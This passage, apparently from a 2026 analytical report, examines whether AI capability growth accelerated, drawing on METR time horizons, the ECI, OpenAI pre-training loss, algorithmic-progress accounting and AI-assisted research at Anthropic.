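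Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for models as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rises almost linearly outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

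The best models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, so Fithian's result implies that METR's chart exaggerates progress in that period compared with the years before and after. Correcting for this would make the speed-up after October 2024 larger. It would also bring the time horizon closer to the ECI, on which the best score hardly rose in the year after GPT-4. Fithian's result also makes the 89-day figure harder to interpret, because a fit that starts in 2024 covers part of the easy stretch and part of the harder one.

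### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6

Projecting forward from an early 2025 model is a simple way to check the old trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after another 346 days, and METR has since estimated its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Each projection below applies a different doubling time to the 60-minute horizon over those 346 days.

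| Doubling time | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.2 hours |
| 131 days | 6.3 hours |
| 89 days | 15 hours |
| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours |

The 207-day rate, which is close to the seven months that METR reported in March 2025, falls short by a factor of almost four. The 89-day rate comes closest, but that is not a successful forecast, because both faster rates come from fits that include models released through November 2025.

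A forecaster in February 2025 would have had less evidence. In the original data, a line through the seven record horizons from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a doubling time of about 214 days, so dropping the models from before 2023 would not have improved the forecast. A line through only the five records since the start of 2024 gives a doubling time of about 151 days, which predicts a horizon of 4.9 hours. Five points are too few to estimate a rate with confidence, but both forecasts were too low.

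A fairer test of the faster rates starts from Claude Opus 4.5, the last model in the January table, which had a time horizon of 320 minutes. Projecting that forward 73 days gives 6.9 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 7.8 hours with 131 days and 9.4 hours with 89 days. All three are below METR's estimate but inside its confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026), so the period is too short to distinguish the rates. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

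METR also changed its method between the two estimates. Its earlier fits penalised large values of β, which made the curves too shallow and overstated the horizons of strong models. On 3 March 2026, METR removed the penalty, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less. The January estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet predates the correction, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 includes it. A 20% cut would mean the uncorrected figure for Opus 4.6 was about 15 hours, so the correction makes growth between the two models look slower.

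Other reasonable choices would lower the newer estimate further. When METR (2026) left out the tasks it had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on five public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR also tried counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's record but cut its horizon to 9 hours, because the curve no longer flattened to fit occasional failures on easy tasks.

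The next table shows the doubling time that each reading would imply if Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at 60 minutes.

| Reading for Claude Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the confidence interval | 66 hours | 57 days |
| METR's main estimate | 12.0 hours | 97 days |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours | 109 days |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 122 days |
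| Bottom of the confidence interval | 5 hours | 149 days |

Every reading implies faster growth than the old seven-month doubling. The old rate would still fit only if the January table also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet far too low. The top of that model's interval is 106 minutes, and growth from there to 5 hours would mean a doubling every 230 days. That combination is unlikely because both models were tested on mostly the same tasks, and an unrepresentative set of tasks would tend to shift both estimates in the same direction. The check supports a speed-up on METR's tasks between early 2025 and early 2026, though the doubling time could be anywhere from about two to five months.

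Errors in the human completion times seem to matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain time estimates, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A bias that grows with task length could still distort the trend. For instance, if METR gave its longest tasks to its most skilled testers, the recorded times would understate how long those tasks take a typical expert, and the available data could not reveal this bias.

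### Above sixteen hours

METR's suite has too few hard tasks to measure the best models of 2026. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed humans on just five of those. None takes longer than 30 hours. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, the data no longer show at what task length its success rate would fall to 50%, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

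When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. At an 89-day doubling time, a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would pass 16 hours in about five weeks. The chart therefore can't show whether growth beyond 16 hours kept its pace, sped up or slowed.

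METR published a new version in November 2026 with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Continued exponential growth would be a straight line on METR's chart, so it fits a lasting change of slope after 2024 better than a temporary jump.

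A separate METR investigation raises the possibility of a second acceleration. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The evidence depends partly on unreleased Anthropic models. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

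The public ECI record shows no second bend of that size. If the best score had risen after October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate predicted by the December 2025 fit, it would have reached about 179 by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month. Both results could be right if Anthropic was gaining on its rivals or if its unreleased models were well ahead of its public ones.

Outsiders can't check which explanation holds because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautions that the index covers easily verified tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would exaggerate any later acceleration.

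## Whether faster capability growth means faster algorithmic progress

A model's test scores depend on the compute used for pre-training, post-training and generating each answer, and on the efficiency of its algorithms. A faster capability trend can come from any of these. The best ECI score rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The same acceleration could have appeared with no change in the pace of algorithmic progress if developers had started enlarging their training runs much faster at that date.

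### The accounting

The simplest version assumes that the index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

S = a + m · (ln C + ln A)

S is the score, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and a and m are constants. If compute grows by a factor of g_C each year and efficiency by a factor of g_A, the score rises by m · ln(g_C · g_A) points a year. For the trend to become r times as steep, effective compute (C · A) has to grow by a factor of (g_C · g_A)^r a year. Dividing that by the new yearly growth factor of compute gives the required yearly growth factor of algorithmic efficiency.

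Suppose compute grows 4.5x a year and algorithms improve at the old rate of 2.83x, so effective compute grows 12.7x. For capability to grow 1.85 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow 12.7^1.85, or about 111x, a year. If compute still grows 4.5x, algorithms would have to supply the remaining 25x, and the compute needed to reach a given capability would halve every 2.6 months instead of every 8. These results depend heavily on the assumed growth of compute.

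| Growth in training compute after the bend | Algorithmic progress required | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 111x a year | 1.8 months |
| 4.5x a year | 25x a year | 2.6 months |
| 10x a year | 11x a year | 3.5 months |
| 20x a year | 5.5x a year | 4.9 months |
| 39x a year | 2.83x a year | 8 months |

The 25x figure is too uncertain to use as an estimate, because r is an exponent and small errors in it produce large errors in the result. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the speed-up, 1.3x to 3.1x, implies algorithmic progress of 6x to about 590x a year. The result also depends on the starting rate. If algorithms had been improving at 1.9x a year, as the retraining experiments suggest once data and tokenizers are included, the required rate would be 12x a year.

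The constant m is also a guess. In the example, a tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 7.5 points, a value chosen so that the assumed growth rates produce the old slope. If a tenfold rise added 10 points instead, the same two slopes would mean that algorithmic progress went from 1.5x a year to about 8x.

The calculation needs a separate term for the compute used to produce longer answers. Suppose that using ten times as much compute per answer is worth half as much as using ten times the training compute, and that compute per answer grows tenfold each year. Algorithms then have to improve only 7.8x a year to produce the steeper slope. But this attributes the whole gain from longer answers to the extra compute, even though models couldn't do much with thirty times as much text before reasoning training. Any division of the credit between reasoning training and compute is therefore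 partly arbitrary.

Training compute poses a similar problem. If some improvements help more in larger runs, as the retraining experiments suggest, A depends on C and the two terms can't be separated cleanly.

### Which inputs grew faster

Larger pre-training runs probably did not cause the acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models grows 4x to 5x a year, far below the 39x in the last row of the table. It also estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. For GPT-5, OpenAI put more of its effort into post-training a smaller model.

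The relevant series is the compute behind the models that set records, not the size of the largest runs. The best scores sometimes come from smaller runs, as the comparison of Grok 4 with GPT-5 showed. Compute for record-setting models may have grown more slowly than 4.5x a year in 2025. If so, other factors must account for more of the capability growth. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) also reports that leading systems went from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, in less than a year, largely without larger training runs.

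Post-training compute grew very fast from almost nothing. Suppose a developer raises reinforcement learning from R1-Zero's 3.75% of pre-training compute to 100% within a year, while pre-training compute grows 4.5x. Reinforcement learning compute rises 120-fold, but total training compute rises only 8.7x, less than twice the 4.5x it would have risen had reinforcement learning's share stayed the same. In the simple accounting, which treats all training operations alike, the extra compute explains rather little of the bend.

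But the simple accounting is probably wrong here. When a developer has done hardly any reinforcement learning, an extra operation of it can raise scores far more than an extra operation of pre-training. Working out how to use reinforcement learning for reasoning was algorithmic progress. Much of what followed was developers moving compute to reinforcement learning, where they had been using too little, and this raises scores without a better algorithm.

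That source of growth runs out. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, seven months after the o1 preview, it said it had increased both reinforcement learning compute and inference-time reasoning by an order of magnitude over o1. If reinforcement learning compute started at 3.75% of pre-training compute and grew tenfold every seven months, it would match pre-training compute in about 16 months, assuming pre-training compute kept growing 4.5x a year. After that, reinforcement learning compute could grow only as fast as the whole budget, unless the developer cut pre-training. Compute per answer is also limited. If answers became thirty times as long every year, each one would use 27,000 times as much compute after three years.

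Growth in a total can also speed up while each input grows at a constant rate, if one input starts small and grows faster than the rest. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of frontier AI companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at a rate of 8x a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic 10x, and much of the acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total. With invented figures, if one company starts at 100 and grows a steady 3.5x a year, and another starts at 10 and grows a steady 10x, their total grows 4.1x in the first year, 4.9x in the second and 6.4x in the third.

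Capability could behave the same way. If post-training had been improving quickly for years but contributed little until 2024, overall capability growth would have sped up once that contribution became large enough to notice. The forecast would then depend on whether the fast-growing component can sustain its pace, and reinforcement learning compute can't.

### OpenAI's pre-training loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* separated pre-training from everything else by reporting the loss of the company's base models, before post-training, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models are below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a bent line to these losses, leaving out one internal model, and finds that the loss fell by about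 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

So the loss hardly changed in 2024 and 2025, while the ECI was rising at its new, faster rate. Zvi infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. His inference fits the evidence on training compute and makes a sudden improvement in OpenAI's pre-training an unlikely cause of the ECI's acceleration in 2024.

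Pre-training algorithms may still have improved, because a developer can use better algorithms either to lower the loss or to reach the same loss with less compute. Zvi notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, though OpenAI released them more than a year apart. If GPT-5.5 took a tenth of the compute to train, that would be tenfold algorithmic progress that doesn't appear on the chart. OpenAI did not publish training compute alongside the losses, so nobody outside the company can calculate the gain.

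The steep part is no easier to convert into effective compute. OpenAI says it does not know the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach on this text. Suppose the loss above the floor is proportional to effective compute to the power −0.1. Reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 then takes about 6 times the effective compute if the floor is zero, but about 750 times if it is 0.6. Larger pre-training runs, rather than better algorithms, could also have supplied much of the increase in effective compute.

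The measurements are also in doubt. Zvi reports a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and says Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact. OpenAI admits that the held-out text is a small sample. It is also all code, so training on more code would lower the loss without making a model better at predicting other text. These doubts don't make the 2026 change look imaginary, but a factor of 7.1 shouldn't be read as sevenfold faster algorithmic progress.

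The public ECI record did not steepen in 2026, even though pre-training at one of the leading companies apparently began improving faster. Perhaps the gains from scaling up reinforcement learning were shrinking by then, and better pre-training made up the difference. This remains a guess, because Anthropic and Google also set records and have published no comparable series.

### Reasoning as one more method in a long series

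The argument for continuity is that algorithmic progress has always come from a succession of methods, and reasoning training may simply have been the next one. The transformer, better data, instruction tuning and mixture-of-experts each gave a large gain and then levelled off or became standard. If every important method gave a 10x gain, the old rate of 2.83x a year would correspond to one such method every 2.2 years, and a 10x gain from reasoning training in late 2024 would roughly continue the trend.

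Almost any single jump is consistent with this argument, so testing it requires looking at how often jumps occur. A rate of 25x a year would need a new 10x method every eight or nine months, or nearly three in two years. If such methods arrived at random at the old average rate, the chance of at least two in two years would be 23%, and of at least three about 6%. Reasoning plus one more such method would therefore be unremarkable, but a few more years at the new pace would be much harder to attribute to luck.

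In a short series, a level shift can look like a slope change. Developers adopted reasoning training at different times and extended it from mathematics to other tasks over many months, so a one-time gain would have appeared as a gradual rise rather than a sudden jump. In the illustrative accounting, a 10x gain equals 7.5 points. Spread over 18 months, it would add 5 points a year to the old slope of 8.3, for a total of 13.3, a little below the slope that Epoch AI found.

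This was a good argument in 2025, but it implies that the trend should have returned to the old slope by about March 2026. Instead, the best score rose from 158.6 that month to 167 in September, or about 17 points a year. Extending the old slope from April 2024 gives only about 149 for September 2026. The gap of nearly 18 points is equivalent to about 220 times as much effective compute, and dividing out 10x for reasoning still leaves 22x. A single level shift can't explain that remainder, but growth in reinforcement learning compute, longer answers and the recent improvement in pre-training plausibly could.

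The objection about benchmarks is more fundamental, because the index's scale comes from the models' own scores. Benchmark designers keep writing questions that current models fail but a program can grade, and developers then train for that kind of question. Equal steps on the index may therefore represent smaller and smaller gains in general ability, which could produce the bend even if general ability did not grow faster.

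The best reply is that METR's time horizon also sped up, and it is based on human working times rather than a difficulty scale fitted to models. But METR's tasks are also mostly checkable programming problems, and the WeirdML index, whose tasks suit the new training less well, showed no acceleration. The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is therefore good evidence that progress sped up on checkable work, but the objection still holds for other work, where this evidence is weak.

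### The dispute over 2024

Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. Those who argue that progress was continuous can reply that the estimated breakpoint came five months before o1's release, and that models without reasoning training improved quickly in those months.

Epoch AI's use of a joined line may explain the early date, but it doesn't explain the improvement in the non-reasoning models. The simplest explanation for that improvement is that a pause had ended. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and the record score then barely moved for a year. Record scores depend on when companies finish and release models as well as on what researchers know how to build. Algorithms may have improved steadily while the record stayed flat, with the results appearing together once several companies had caught up. Better training data and distillation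 could have contributed too, but nobody has measured how much they added in those months.

There were probably two causes, the end of the pause in the spring and reasoning training in the autumn, but a line with a single bend combines them into one date. The distinction matters because, without GPT-4 in the non-reasoning trend, the later slope is only 1.3 times as steep as the earlier one. Under the same assumptions as before, that requires algorithmic progress of 6x a year instead of 25x.

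Ho and colleagues' central estimate, based on benchmark scores and training compute, is also 6x a year. The match is partly luck, because their range ran from 1x to 50x and leaving out GPT-4 starts the series at the end of a plateau. Still, a rise from about 3x to about 6x a year, some of it a one-time gain, needs much less evidence to support it than a jump to 25x.

### AI systems that help with the research

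Many people at AI companies now expect a further break because AI systems are speeding up the research that improves them. That speedup can't have caused the change in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes 2023 to 2025 as years when staff used chatbots for short pieces of code and copied out the results. Agents that write and edit whole files came in 2025 and 2026.

Anthropic also reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It's hard to know how this affects the pace of research. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the same project would take 56% as long, a speed-up of only 1.8x. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from the same figure that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was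 before 2025, which is doubtful when agents write the code, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

Doubling researchers' output would not double the pace of progress in any case, because ideas also need compute to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

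With R&D compute held constant, doubling labour raises the pace of progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. Doubling the pace would take 3.5 times the labour.

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose during 2026. Its February risk report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) found provided little evidence because of its size, its wording and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August report said AI had significantly sped up internal research, but Anthropic did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast. Zvi reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more.

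METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal benchmark scores, compute figures and about 15 interviews. In its November assessment, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

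METR's baseline period falls almost entirely after the 2024 bend, so if the finding is right, growth accelerated a second time. The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's version of the ECI. Infobae reports that the figure was 1.7 in an earlier system card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, and rose when METR added models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those models finished training between July and October 2026, so the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 comes from a few very recent data points.

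METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If METR is right and Anthropic resembled the rest of the frontier, the same accounting can be applied from a baseline of 4.5x a year for compute and 6x for algorithms. A slope 1.9 times as steep would then require algorithms to improve more than 100x a year. Even a slope 1.5 times as steep, the bottom of the confidence interval, would require about 31x. Progress that fast is possible, but it seems more likely that the index has become a poor guide to effective compute, for instance because reinforcement learning now targets the kinds of tasks in the index.

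The share of the acceleration that comes from AI is even less certain. METR estimates it at about 80%, according to Infobae, though METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. In Greenblatt's model, a 12-fold rise in labour alone would make progress 3.9 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range.

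Tadepalli objects that the 80% figure leaves out R&D compute, which is used to test ideas and is separate from the compute for a final training run. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for R&D compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. For example, if labour were 1.8 times as productive and R&D compute were 2.3 times its old trend, the pace of progress would double, and AI would be responsible for 47% of the increase.

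Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was indirectly responsible for that share too. The distinction still matters for a forecast, because an acceleration that depends on R&D compute will slow when the company can't get more chips, however good its research agents become. METR saw no evidence of a serious shortage of compute, data or new algorithms in the next 12 months, but said its view had changed several times and it wasn't confident.

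Outsiders can't settle the question because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that he shares many of METR's conclusions and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

OpenAI explains its own acceleration differently, attributing the steep fall in pre-training loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation. The two companies may differ, and they are describing different measures. OpenAI also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, and that AI could conceivably find a rush of pre-training advances as soon as 2027.
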